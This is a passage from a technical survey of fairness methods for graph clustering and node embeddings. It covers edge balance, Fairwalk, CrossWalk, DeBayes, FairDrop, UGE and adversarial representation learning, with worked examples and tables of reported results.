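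In tests on synthetic networks, there was a smooth trade-off between modularity and fairness only when the groups were mixed within the dense parts of the network. When each dense part contained a single group and the groups were equal in size, modularity stayed near 0.75 for every α below 1, while fairness varied widely with the order in which the program merged communities.

### Counting links as well as nodes

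A cluster can have the right mix of people even if its groups have no contact with each other. With fairlets in the variant graph, b1 and b2 may end up in a cluster with r3 and r4. That cluster would have a balance of 1, but none of its links would join a red node to a blue one.

Liu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Dual Node and Edge Fairness-Aware Graph Partition*, therefore propose edge balance:

edge balance = log(links between groups in the cluster) / log(possible pairs from different groups)

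The measure is defined as 0 when there are no links between the colours. The example cluster scores 0. The other cluster, with r1, r2, b3 and b4, has two of the four possible links between the colours, so it scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. The logarithms make the measure lenient for large clusters. With 100 nodes of each colour there are 10,000 possible pairs, and 100 links are enough for a score of 0.5, although they join only 1% of the pairs.

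The method learns vectors for nodes and links that are meant to hide the groups from an adversary, a second model trained to recover them. It then applies ordinary spectral clustering to the result. The method doesn't guarantee balanced clusters, so the evidence for balance is experimental. The table gives the node balance of the least balanced cluster.

| Network and groups | Ceiling | Ordinary spectral | Fair spectral | Liu and colleagues |
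|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (US and overseas players) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Friendship (girls and boys at a French high school) | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Facebook (girls and boys at the same school) | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Ok97 (students by gender) | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| UNC28 (students by gender) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The new method did better than both spectral methods on all five networks, but plain k-means did better still on Ok97, with 0.71. The new method also had the highest edge balance in the least balanced cluster on every network.

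Fair spectral clustering produced less balanced clusters than the ordinary version on four of the five networks. This is surprising because Kleindessner and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that the fairness constraint improved average balance on the French school's networks. The average balances that Liu and colleagues report are also lower with the constraint, so the choice between average and minimum balance does not explain the conflict, but different implementations or settings might.

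### Giving every person representatives

Clusters with proportional numbers of each colour can also leave individuals badly represented. Suppose each person in the original eight-node graph is similar to one other person of the same colour, perhaps in age. The pairs are r1 and r2, r3 and r4, b1 and b2, and b3 and b4. Putting r1, r2, b1 and b2 in one cluster and the rest in the other gives balance 1, but r1 and r2 have nobody like them in the second cluster. Swapping r2 and b2 with r3 and b3 puts one member of every pair in each cluster and keeps RatioCut at 4.

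Gupta and Dukkipati (2021), in *Consistency of Constrained Spectral Clustering under Graph Induced Fair Planted Partitions*, turn this idea into a constraint. They use a second graph, the representation graph, whose links join people who can represent each other. If 30% of all nodes can represent a person, that person's representatives must make up 30% of every cluster. With R as the adjacency matrix of this graph, n as the number of nodes and **1** as a column of ones, the condition is

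R (I − **11**ᵀ/n) H = 0

If the representation graph joins every node to itself and to all members of its group, the condition reduces to proportional representation. The graph can also combine several attributes, including numerical ones such as age. The clustering program needs only the graph, not the attributes used to build it.

*On consistency of constrained spectral clustering under representation-aware stochastic block model* (2022) gives an example with 24 nodes, each of which has six representatives, including itself. The nodes are split into two clusters of equal size, each with equal numbers from both groups, yet one node has five of its representatives in one cluster and only one in the other.

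Like the old constraint, the new one ensures representation only if H describes actual clusters, as Gupta and Dukkipati point out, and their algorithm also ends with k-means. They prove that the algorithm recovers almost all of the correct clusters on random graphs with such clusters built in. The proof assumes that all clusters have the same size and that every node has the same number of representatives, spread evenly over the clusters. Some representation graphs make the requirement impossible to meet; for example, a person with only two representatives can't have one in each of three clusters.

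They also clustered 214 countries by their trade in 182 products, and used trade in another 182 products to build the representation graph, which defines which countries can represent which. If each cluster set a joint economic policy, every country would want trading partners in every cluster. An approximate version of the algorithm achieved more individual balance relative to RatioCut than fair spectral clustering, which had to estimate the groups by clustering the representation graph first.

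### When proportional clusters do harm

*Fair Clustering* (2024), a critique of the field, warns that fair clustering can cause harm that ordinary clustering would not. Mixing the groups may separate people who depend on each other. In the original eight-node graph, proportional clusters cut eight links, twice as many as clusters that separate the colours. If the red nodes were members of a language minority who shared health advice with each other, the proportional clusters would break up their network. A leader in a mixed cluster might also have no contact with half its members.

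Whether balance matters depends on what the clusters are for. If an organization uses them to form school groups, design an experiment or decide which news articles people see together, the composition of each cluster directly affects its members, so there is good reason to control it. But if a researcher wants to know how a community is organized, proportional clusters would hide the segregation the researcher should find.

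For the health programme, the communities found by ordinary clustering may be more useful because advice travels along their links. The programme can still treat groups fairly by applying the fairness requirement to the choice of leaders rather than to the clusters, and choosing more leaders from communities where a minority is concentrated.

### A routine for checking a clustering

Where balanced clusters are the aim, the following checks need only the graph, the groups and the final clusters:

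1. Count the members of each group in every cluster, and compare each group's share with its share of the whole graph. With three or more groups, balance alone is not enough.
2. Compute the balance of each cluster, and report the lowest value as well as an average weighted by cluster size. The lowest value reveals a cluster that excludes a group.
3. Divide the size of the smallest group by that of the largest to obtain the ceiling, and report it next to the balance. In small clusters, exact proportions may be impossible because people come in whole numbers. A cluster of five can't be 10% red.
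4. Report RatioCut or NCut, computed from the final clusters and not from the eigenvectors, and give the same figures for ordinary spectral clustering with the same number of clusters.

For the variant graph, the report would look like this:

| Final step | Red and blue in each cluster | Lowest balance | Weighted average | Ceiling | RatioCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0 and 2; 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 | 1.33 |
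| Fairlets | 2 and 2; 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both rows start from the same eigenvectors, which meet the fairness constraint exactly.

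## Node embeddings that hide group membership

A company can compute a vector for each node once and reuse the vectors for many tasks, such as suggesting friends or predicting what a user will like. If the vectors reveal a user's gender or nationality, that information can affect all of these tasks.

### How random walks produce the vectors

DeepWalk and node2vec, two standard methods, begin by running several random walks from every node and recording the nodes each walk visits. DeepWalk chooses each next node uniformly from the current node's neighbours, while node2vec has settings that keep the walk near its start or send it further away. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) used 20 walks of 80 nodes from every node and vectors of 128 numbers.

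The second stage adjusts the vectors until each node's vector predicts which nodes appear close to it in the walks. If f(u) is the vector of node u, the model's probability of finding node w near u is

P(w | u) = exp(f(u) · f(w)) / Σₓ exp(f(u) · f(x))

and training maximizes the product of these probabilities over all the pairs in the recorded walks. Nodes that keep the same company in the walks end up with similar vectors.

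The embeddings pick up homophily from the walks. In the eight-node graph, a walk that starts at a red node is at a red node with probability 3/4 after one step, 5/8 after two and 9/16 after three. Red nodes therefore appear mostly near other red nodes, and training moves their vectors closer together even though it is not given the colours.

### Two harms and two measures

Representation bias measures how much the vectors disclose. In the version that Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, use, a classifier learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the vectors of some nodes, and the other nodes serve as a test. For each group s, AUCₛ is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of s a higher score for belonging to s than a random non-member. Representation bias is the average over groups, weighted by size:

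representation bias = Σₛ (|Vₛ| / n) AUCₛ

(The published formula divides by the group's size, but according to the accompanying text, larger groups count for more.) A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every node correctly. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) instead uses balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each group, averaged across groups. Chance is then 50% with two groups and 20% with five.

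Dyadic parity concerns a different harm, segregation. A dyad is a pair of nodes, and Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, require that predicted links be equally likely between groups and within them:

P(link predicted | S ≠ S′) = P(link predicted | S = S′)

They also report the ratio of the left side to the right. A ratio of 1 is fair, and lower values mean that the predictions favour links within groups. In the eight-node graph, a predictor that reproduces the existing links predicts a link for all 12 same-colour pairs and for 4 of the 16 mixed pairs, so the ratio is 1/4.

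Counting all same-group pairs together can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a site recommends all six red-red pairs, none of the six blue-blue pairs and eight of the 16 mixed pairs. Dyadic parity holds because the site recommends half of the same-colour pairs and half of the mixed pairs, even though it never recommends one blue person to another. Buyl and De Bie instead compute the rate for each combination of groups and report the largest difference, which is 1 here. They also apply equal opportunity by comparing the rates only among pairs that are actually linked.

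A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the other. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* that predictions can be fair in one task, perhaps because someone corrected them afterwards, while the vectors still carry the attribute into other tasks. Even if the vectors hide the group, the predicted links may be unfair when the predictor also uses other information about the nodes.

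### Balancing the steps of the walk

Fairwalk changes only the first stage. At each step it picks one of the groups among the current node's neighbours, all equally likely, and then picks a neighbour from that group at random. If g(u) is the number of groups among the neighbours of u, a neighbour w has the probability

P(u → w) = 1 / (g(u) × number of u's neighbours in w's group)

In the eight-node graph, the chance that a step stays in the same group falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and the walk is equally likely to be at a red or a blue node after any number of steps. The steps are the same as in the neighbourhood version of locally fair PageRank at φ = 1/2.

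When a node's neighbours all belong to one group, locally fair PageRank jumps to an unlinked node of the missing colour, but Fairwalk has only one group to choose from, so g(u) is 1 and every neighbour keeps its ordinary probability. In the variant graph of the previous section, r3 and r4 have only red neighbours, and b1 to b4 already have one neighbour of each colour. Fairwalk therefore changes the step probabilities only at r1 and r2, where the chance of staying red falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

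Many real nodes are like r3. *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) examined Cora, a network of citations between scientific papers, using each paper's topic as the sensitive attribute. In about 90% of neighbourhoods, all the neighbours had the same topic.

CrossWalk, by Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, tries to solve this by steering walks toward the border between groups before they reach it. It first runs ordinary trial walks from every node v and records m(v), the share of visited nodes that belong to other groups. It then reweights the links out of each node:

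- The neighbours in the node's own group together receive 1 − α, divided in proportion to m(u)ᵖ.
- Each other group among the neighbours receives an equal part of α, divided among its members in the same way.

If all of a node's neighbours are in its own group, they receive all the probability. In the variant graph, trial walks of two steps give m = 0.34 at r1 and r2, which have blue neighbours, and 0.13 at r3 and r4, which do not. An ordinary walk at r3 moves to r1 or r2 with probability 2/3. CrossWalk raises this to 0.84 with p = 1 and to 0.93 with p = 2. Deep inside a large group, however, the trial walks may never reach another group. Then m is zero for all of a node's neighbours, and the formula leaves the weights undefined.

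Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that any α below a node's existing share of cross-group links makes crossing rarer, and they recommend larger values for networks with more such links. In the original eight-node graph, m is the same everywhere, so p has no effect and the chance of staying in one's group is 1 − α. With α = 1/2 the walk matches Fairwalk's. With α = 0.1 it stays with probability 0.9 and is more segregated than the ordinary walk.

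### Giving the model the group in advance

DeBayes leaves the links alone and removes the reason for the vectors to encode the group. It builds on conditional network embedding, which combines the vectors Z with a prior, a set of link probabilities fixed before training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the graph G given the vectors is

P(G | Z) = P(Z | G) P(G) / P(Z)

The term P(Z | G) is higher when linked nodes have vectors that are close together and unlinked nodes have vectors that are far apart. If the prior already makes a link likely, the vectors need to encode little more about it, so the two nodes needn't be close.

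During training, the prior uses the number of neighbours each node has in each group. In the eight-node graph, r1 is linked to all three other red nodes and to one of four blue ones. The prior therefore gives each red pair a probability of 1 and each pair of r1 with a blue node a probability of 1/4. The vectors only have to encode which blue node is r1's neighbour, so training places r1 near b1 without needing to separate the colours.

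For prediction, DeBayes switches to a prior based only on each node's total number of links. In the example, this prior gives every pair the same probability, 4/7. Keeping the first prior would bring group information back into the predictions. The second prior can also carry group information if one group tends to have more links. In that case, Buyl and De Bie suggest a prior based only on the graph's overall density.

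Adding more attributes makes the training prior more detailed, but Buyl and De Bie warn that if the prior determines the whole graph, the vectors will have nothing useful left to capture. The method requires attributes with a limited number of values, so age has to be grouped into brackets. On networks with more than 66,000 nodes, Wang and colleagues found that the method's vectors were barely better than random ones at predicting links.

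### Changing the links or their weights

FairDrop deletes links at random, but deletes links within a group more often than links between groups. It keeps a link between groups with probability 1/2 + δ and a link within a group with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ is between 0 and 1/2. At δ = 0, both kinds of link are equally likely to be deleted, and at δ = 1/2, FairDrop deletes every link within a group. It makes a new random selection from the full graph for each round of training, so the model trains on most links at some point.

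Laclau and colleagues alter the adjacency matrix once, before any embedding method sees it. They treat each node's row of the matrix as a description of the node and use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one set of points into another, to match the rows of the two groups. Each row then moves toward its match. In the eight-node graph, the rows of r1 and b1 differ in all eight entries, but those of r1 and b2 differ in only four. One cheapest matching pairs r1 with b2, r2 with b1, r3 with b4, and r4 with b3. Because the groups are equal in size, each row becomes the average of itself and its match:

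```
               r1  r2  r3  r4  b1  b2  b3  b4
r1 before       0   1   1   1   1   0   0   0
b2 before       0   1   0   0   1   0   1   1
both after      0   1   ½   ½   1   0   ½   ½
```

The repaired rows of r1 and b2 are identical, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two nodes. But the repair also moves half of the weight on some real links to pairs that were never linked. An optional term, weighted by λ, keeps nodes that were similar before the repair similar afterwards, which preserves more of the original structure but also more of the bias.

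Wang and colleagues' unbiased graph embedding (UGE) changes how much each link counts in training without changing the graph. It assumes that a general process first made links without regard to attributes, and that attributes then multiplied the chance of a link by a factor R, which depends on the two nodes' groups. For each combination of groups, UGE estimates R as the combination's share of all links divided by its share of all node pairs. In the eight-node graph, same-colour pairs have 3/4 of the links and, by the paper's way of counting, half of the pairs, so R is 1.5 for same-colour pairs and 0.5 for mixed pairs. If colour is the only attribute, UGE divides each link's contribution by R, giving same-colour links a weight of 2/3 and mixed links a weight of 2. Unlike Fairwalk, UGE can also reduce the influence of same-colour links at nodes that have only same-colour links.

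The three methods have the same effect on the balance of links in this graph:

| | Same-colour links (12 pairs) | Mixed links (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 12 | 4 |
| FairDrop at δ = 0.25, average copy | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal-transport repair, total weight | 8 | 8 |
| UGE, total weight | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal, but there are fewer same-colour pairs, so the rate for mixed pairs is still 3/4 of the rate for same-colour pairs. This gap exists because a node can't be linked to itself, and it becomes negligible in large graphs. FairDrop produces an even split only because of the numbers in this example. If 90% of the original links were within groups, 75% of the remaining links would be within groups with the same δ.

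Wang and colleagues prove that, on average over random graphs, the reweighted training objective equals the objective on a graph that formed without the sensitive attribute. The theorem requires the true factors R and assumes that a single factor describes everyone in each combination of groups. Real preferences vary more than that, as Altenburger and Ugander found for gender.

A second version of UGE adds a penalty when the average predicted score for a combination of groups differs from the average over all pairs. A third version uses both the penalty and the weights.

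### How well the vectors hide the group

Spinelli and colleagues tested three methods on a network of 3,980 computer scientists from DBLP, with the continent of each scientist's institution as the sensitive attribute. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict the continent from the embeddings, a task where guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Link prediction accuracy |
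|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBayes | 20.0% | 63.9% | 20.9% | 87–92% |
| Fairwalk | 53.5% | 74.2% | 20.8% | 91–94% |
| FairDrop with node2vec | 31.6% | 34.4% | 20.0% | 87–88% |

All three methods appear to hide the continent when tested only with the random forest. DeBayes also hides it from logistic regression, but a neural network recovers it from DeBayes's embeddings for most authors. Buyl and De Bie had found the same weakness on DBLP with a support vector machine, another classifier that can learn curved boundaries. FairDrop hid the continent best overall, but made link prediction somewhat worse. It was also the fastest, taking 50 seconds, while Fairwalk took almost five minutes and DeBayes took 33 minutes.

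Logistic regression misses so much because it can only detect a trend in one direction. In the variant graph, fair spectral clustering gave all red nodes the value 0 and the blue nodes 1/2 or −1/2. Both colours average zero, so the best logistic regression gives every node a 50% probability of being red. A neural network can learn that the red nodes are the ones near zero and classify all eight nodes correctly. In general, logistic regression fitted to all the nodes cannot detect group membership whenever the vectors satisfy mean parity. Hiding the group from every classifier requires distributional parity, which means that the vectors have the same distribution in every group.

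A stricter test gives the classifier the vectors of two linked nodes together. On a Facebook network of 4,039 users, the neural network identified gender from single vectors with 50% to 59% accuracy, depending on the embedding method. From pairs, it reached 92% with DeBayes and 99% with Fairwalk and FairDrop. The increase may be partly due to memorization, since each user appears in many pairs and the neural network may have learned a user's gender from other pairs during training.

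Fairwalk did worst on MovieLens-100k, a network of 100,000 ratings that joins users to films. Buyl and De Bie found that its vectors revealed users' gender more than ordinary node2vec's did and predicted links less well. Users in this network link only to films, which have no gender, so Fairwalk has nothing to balance at a user and can only change the steps from films back to users. Wang and colleagues left Fairwalk out of their MovieLens tests for this reason. On DBLP, Fairwalk had no significant effect on the vectors or the predicted links. Buyl and De Bie suggest that the network is too sparse, with an average of only 3.5 links per author, so many authors have co-authors from a single continent. DeBayes did much better on MovieLens, where neither of Buyl and De Bie's two classifiers could recover gender, age or occupation from its vectors.

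Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to predict users' regions from node2vec vectors in a sample of 66,569 people on Pokec, a Slovak social network. The predictions were correct for 87% of users with no correction, 85% with Fairwalk, 84% with an adversarial method and 63% with the combined version of UGE, compared with 50% for random vectors. UGE hid region far better than Fairwalk but not completely, and a stronger classifier might recover more. Predictions of gender were only 52% accurate even without correction, so there was little gender information to remove.

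### How fair the predicted links are

Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on friend recommendations for Instagram users in London and Los Angeles. Software inferred the users' gender and race from their profile pictures. Fairwalk reduced the variance of recommendation rates across all combinations of groups by at least 61% in both cities. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical gap between rates fell by at least 38%. Fairwalk's precision and recall on real friendships were always lower than node2vec's.

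They also compared each group's average share of the recommendations with an equal split. In Los Angeles, the share of users classified as African rose from 22% to 28%, closer to the equal split of one third. But these users made up 22% of the network, so the original share already met the standard of proportional representation.

Khajehnejad and colleagues evaluated CrossWalk by yet another measure, how equal the accuracy of its link predictions is across types of link. They tested it on friendships among Rice University students, grouped by age, and on a Twitter network grouped by political leaning. Its accuracy varied less across types of link than Fairwalk's did, but was slightly lower overall. They present equal accuracy as a form of statistical parity, but a perfect predictor is equally accurate for every type of link and still reproduces all of the segregation in the graph.

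Laclau and colleagues measured representation bias (using logistic regression) and dyadic parity in the same experiment. In the table, link AUC is the probability that a real link scores higher than a missing one, and the parity ratio is 1 when links between groups are as likely as links within them.

| Method | Blogs: link AUC | Blogs: representation bias | Blogs: parity ratio | DBLP: link AUC | DBLP: representation bias | DBLP: parity ratio |
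|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Fairwalk | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| node2vec after repair | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Conditional network embedding | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| DeBayes | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Conditional network embedding after repair | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 1.29 |

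On DBLP, DeBayes has a nearly ideal representation bias score of 0.51, but it predicts links between continents at only 4% of the rate at which it predicts links within them. A site that checked only the embeddings would wrongly conclude that its recommendations were fair.

The repair overshoots on DBLP, where links between continents become more likely than links within them, and link AUC falls by about 20 points. With the optional term at λ = 1, node2vec reaches a ratio of 1.02 on DBLP but only 0.25 on Blogs, so a setting that achieves parity on one network can fall far short of it on another. The theorem behind the repair doesn't rule out such a low ratio, because it only bounds the ratio for pairs from above, by a related ratio for single nodes. Unfairness to mixed pairs means a low ratio, so a guarantee would need a lower bound.

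The evidence for FairDrop's effect on predicted links is weak. When Spinelli and colleagues used it to train a GCN on Cora, the gap between the rates of predicted links within and between topics fell only from 53.5 to 52.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that FairDrop widened the gap from 37.0 to 43.2 points, though it raised link AUC from 0.84 to 0.91. Their own method, FairNeigh, which adds links until a node's neighbourhood is more evenly mixed, also widened the gap, to 40.9 points. Cora is also a poor guide to social networks, because a paper's topic isn't a sensitive attribute in the usual sense and predicting fewer citations within a topic mostly means predicting citations badly.

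### Later benchmarks and the missing guarantee

Fairwalk and CrossWalk are still common baselines, including in the 2025 tests of fair PageRank by Wang, Zhou and Gionis. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared them with five methods based on graph neural networks on seven datasets, where the task was to predict a label for each node, such as whether a client would default. The two walk-based methods ranked best on both ΔSP and ΔEO. Dong and colleagues think this is partly because these methods ignore the nodes' other attributes, which can themselves be biased.

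Some of these small gaps come from classifiers with little predictive power. On the German credit data, CrossWalk reduced ΔSP from DeepWalk's 10.4 percentage points to 0.35, but its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. Fairwalk's result on one sample of Pokec is more convincing, since ΔSP fell from 5.5 points to 0.6 while AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.65. On the Credit dataset, neither method reduced the gap by more than half a point.

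None of these methods guarantees a target level of parity, either in the vectors or in the predicted links. Fairwalk and CrossWalk set the probabilities of single steps, but the recommendations depend on the trained vectors and on the classifier that uses them. The settings α, δ and λ control how strongly a method intervenes, and the resulting parity has to be measured on each network.

A site that needs a fixed level of dyadic parity can instead impose it on the final list. In the eight-node graph, predicting the three highest-scoring same-colour pairs and the four highest-scoring mixed pairs gives each kind a rate of exactly 1/4, whatever the embedding. Like other post-processing, this requires knowing everyone's group and does not hide group membership in the vectors.

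## Adversarial training for parity

The methods in the previous section alter the walks, the links or the prior, and a separate classifier then measures how much the finished vectors reveal about the sensitive attribute. Adversarial training includes such a classifier, called the adversary, in the training itself. The adversary learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the vectors, while the main model learns vectors that make this prediction harder.

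### Two models trained against each other

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that turns its data into vectors and sells them. Some buyers will care only about accurate predictions, and others may want to discriminate. During training, a classifier stands in for the buyers who want accuracy, and an adversary stands in for those who want to discriminate.

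Let E be the encoder that computes the vectors, C the classifier and A the adversary. The minimax objective is

min over E and C, max over A: L_task(E, C) − λ L_adv(E, A)

In the objective L_task − λL_adv, L_task is the classifier's loss and L_adv is the adversary's. Both fall as predictions improve. Because L_adv is subtracted, the adversary raises the objective by improving its predictions, and the encoder lowers it by making the adversary's predictions worse. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to that of the task, which for node embeddings is often link prediction.

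A training round has two steps:

1. Hold the encoder and classifier fixed, and change the adversary slightly to reduce L_adv.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, and change the encoder and classifier slightly to reduce L_task − λ L_adv.

Suppose an encoder gives every red node in the eight-node graph the value 1 and every blue node −1. The adversary gives a node with value z the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wz)) of being red. The weight w starts at 0, so every node gets a probability of 1/2. If L_adv is the usual logarithmic loss, step 1 with a step size of 1 raises w to 0.5, and the adversary gives the correct colour a probability of 0.62. In step 2, the adversary's part of the objective moves the values of the two colours closer together. If each node moves by the full gradient of its own loss, red goes from 1 to 0.81 and blue from −1 to −0.81.

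With λ ten times as large, red would move to −0.89 and blue to 0.89. The colours would have swapped places but still be perfectly separated, so the adversary would only need to reverse the sign of w. Training can oscillate like this without converging.

### What the best adversary would guarantee

The total variation distance T measures how far apart the two groups' vectors are. For any set B of possible vectors, compare the share of red nodes with vectors in B to the share of blue nodes. T is the largest difference over all sets:

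T = max over B of | P(z in B | red) − P(z in B | blue) |

It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of vectors, which is distributional parity, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

A binary classifier that uses only the vectors predicts positive for the nodes in some set B. Its ΔSP is the difference for that set, so it can't exceed T.

The adversary also has to choose a set. If it guesses red for vectors in B and blue for all others, its balanced accuracy is

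½ [P(z in B | red) + 1 − P(z in B | blue)]

With the best choice of B, the adversary's balanced accuracy is (1 + T)/2. If the difference is largest in blue's favour, the adversary swaps its guesses. T is therefore twice the best balanced accuracy, minus 1. If no adversary can do better than 0.6, no classifier built on the vectors can have a ΔSP above 0.2, whatever it predicts.

Ordinary accuracy is misleading here when the groups differ in size. In a network that is 90% blue, always guessing blue gives an accuracy of 0.9 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

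In the original eight-node graph, fair spectral clustering gives each red node the same vector as its blue partner. T is 0 for these vectors because any classifier that uses them alone gives both partners the same output. This guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who combines the vectors with other data, such as the original links.

### Why a trained adversary proves less

Training produces one adversary of one type, and its accuracy is only a lower bound on the accuracy of the best possible adversary. A trained adversary with a balanced accuracy of 0.6 shows that T is at least 0.2, but a guarantee requires an upper bound on T.

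The variant graph shows how large the error can be. Logistic regression can't separate the colours in the values that fair spectral clustering computes for this graph (see the previous section), so such an adversary would give an encoder no training signal to change them. But T is 1, because the red nodes are all at 0 and the blue ones at 1/2 or −1/2. Even a classifier that selects every node above 1/4 picks half the blue nodes and no red ones, for a ΔSP of 0.5.

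*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) reports attacks on the vectors that three adversarial methods produced for Adult, a standard dataset of census records. The table shows how accurately adversaries recovered the sensitive attribute.

| Method | Adversary of the type used in training | Other adversary |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR (Madras and colleagues) | 72.1% | 84.6% |
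| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

Simple preprocessing of the vectors was enough to recover the attribute from MaxEnt-ARL, which had seemed to hide it completely. The attack on LAFTR used three layers of 200 neurons each, whereas LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of eight.

Balunović and colleagues' own method uses invertible networks, so the best adversary can be calculated from an estimate of the data distribution. On Adult, this gave an upper limit of 61.1% on the adversary's accuracy, and the attack reached 59.6%. Accuracy on the main task was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. The limit is only as reliable as the estimate, which is easier to make for tables with a few columns than for large graphs.

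Another approach tests the finished encoder on new data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, warn that limits estimated from training data can be too low because of overfitting. Their method trains an encoder and then a separate adversary on one part of the data, and measures the adversary's ΔSP on the rest. If the upper confidence limit on ΔSP exceeds a threshold chosen by the user, the method returns no encoder. Six earlier methods either exceeded the threshold at least 10% of the time or predicted less well.

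This guarantee still assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible and that the data points are independent. Nodes in a graph are not independent, because each node's vector depends on its neighbours.

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adversary with a penalty on a statistical measure of the dependence between the vectors and the group. Its theorem limits the gap between the groups' average scores, but a small gap does not guarantee a small ΔSP. In the variant graph the gap is zero, yet the cut-off at 1/4 still gives a ΔSP of 0.5.

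### Why parity does not give equal opportunity

If the vectors are independent of the group, every classifier built on them satisfies statistical parity. Equal opportunity concerns only nodes with a positive label, and the vectors of those nodes can still differ between groups.

In the first section's example, where r1, r2, r3 and b1 have positive labels, selecting the first two pairs gave a ΔSP of 0 but a ΔEO of 1/3. A classifier can still make that selection when partners have identical vectors, which make T equal 0. Selecting the first three pairs would bring ΔEO to 0, but the training does not favour that choice.

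Both selections make two errors, and no classifier can make fewer with these vectors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, whether or not the method is adversarial. A group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate, so when both groups have the same selection rate, their errors must make up the whole difference between the base rates. Here that difference is 1/2, which in groups of four means at least two errors in total.

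Madras and colleagues change the adversary to match the fairness definition. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the encoder must hide the group separately among positive and negative nodes. For equal opportunity, the encoder only needs to hide the group among positive nodes.

In the example, an encoder could give all four positive nodes one vector and all four negative nodes another. Every classifier would then have a ΔEO of 0, and one classifier would make no errors. But T would be 1/2, and an adversary trained for statistical parity would penalize these vectors. Hiding the group only within each label requires labels during training, which a company may not have if it doesn't know what buyers will predict.

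### Letting users choose which attributes to hide

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) imagine a site where users can click a button to have their gender ignored in recommendations. Another user might want the site to ignore age, or both. With ten attributes there are 1,024 possible combinations, too many to train a separate encoder for each.

Their method trains one filter per attribute. A filter is a small neural network that takes a node's vector and returns a new one of the same length. If a user chooses a set S of attributes to hide, the site averages the outputs of the filters in S:

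z(u, S) = (1/|S|) Σ₍k in S₎ filter_k(E(u))

In each training step, the method includes each attribute in S with probability 1/2. For each chosen attribute, an adversary then tries to predict it from the averaged vector. The filters must learn to work in combination, because gender information that passes through the age filter would end up in the average. The method updates the adversaries five times for every encoder update, because with fewer updates they were too weak to guide the encoder.

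In theory, the vectors carry no information about the attribute if the models are flexible enough, the adversary is always optimal and λ goes to infinity. An encoder can also remove this information by giving every node the same vector, which is useless, so in practice increasing λ hides the attribute better but lowers accuracy.

Bose and Hamilton tested the filters on three networks. MovieLens-1M contains a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and the sensitive attributes were gender, age and occupation. The Reddit network links 366,797 users to the communities where they commented in November 2017. Reddit has no public user attributes, so they trained the filters to hide whether a user had commented in each of ten randomly chosen popular communities. The Freebase network contains facts about 14,940 entities, and the three most common type labels served as artificial sensitive attributes.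 After training, they tested whether a new classifier could recover the attributes.

| Network | Recovery of the attributes (AUC) | Performance on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | gender from 0.71 to 0.51 | typical rating error from 0.865 to 1.01 |
| Reddit | close to chance | roughly 10% worse |
| Freebase | from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81 | average rank of the right answer from 285 to 542 |

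The method hid gender almost completely on MovieLens and sharply reduced the gap between the average ratings it predicted for men and women. Bose and Hamilton report a performance loss of roughly 10% on both MovieLens and Reddit, but the MovieLens figures in the table show a loss of 17%. On Freebase, the method lost much of its accuracy and still didn't hide the attributes. An entity's type largely determines which facts can be true of it, so removing the type removes information the task needs.

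On MovieLens, training the filters together worked better than training a separate encoder for each attribute, but on Reddit it worked worse. The Reddit filters also worked on combinations of attributes that never occurred in training, where the AUC for recovering the attributes was only 0.025 higher than for combinations that did.

The new classifier had the same size and structure as the adversary used in training, so these results don't rule out recovery by a stronger one. Hiding each attribute separately also doesn't hide combinations. If young women, older women, young men and older men were groups of equal size, and young women and older men received one vector while everyone else received another, the vector would reveal neither age nor gender alone, but it would narrow the four possible combinations to two. Bose and Hamilton add that user choice could create inequality, for example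 if women asked for the filter more often than men and so received less accurate recommendations.

### FairGNN and missing attributes

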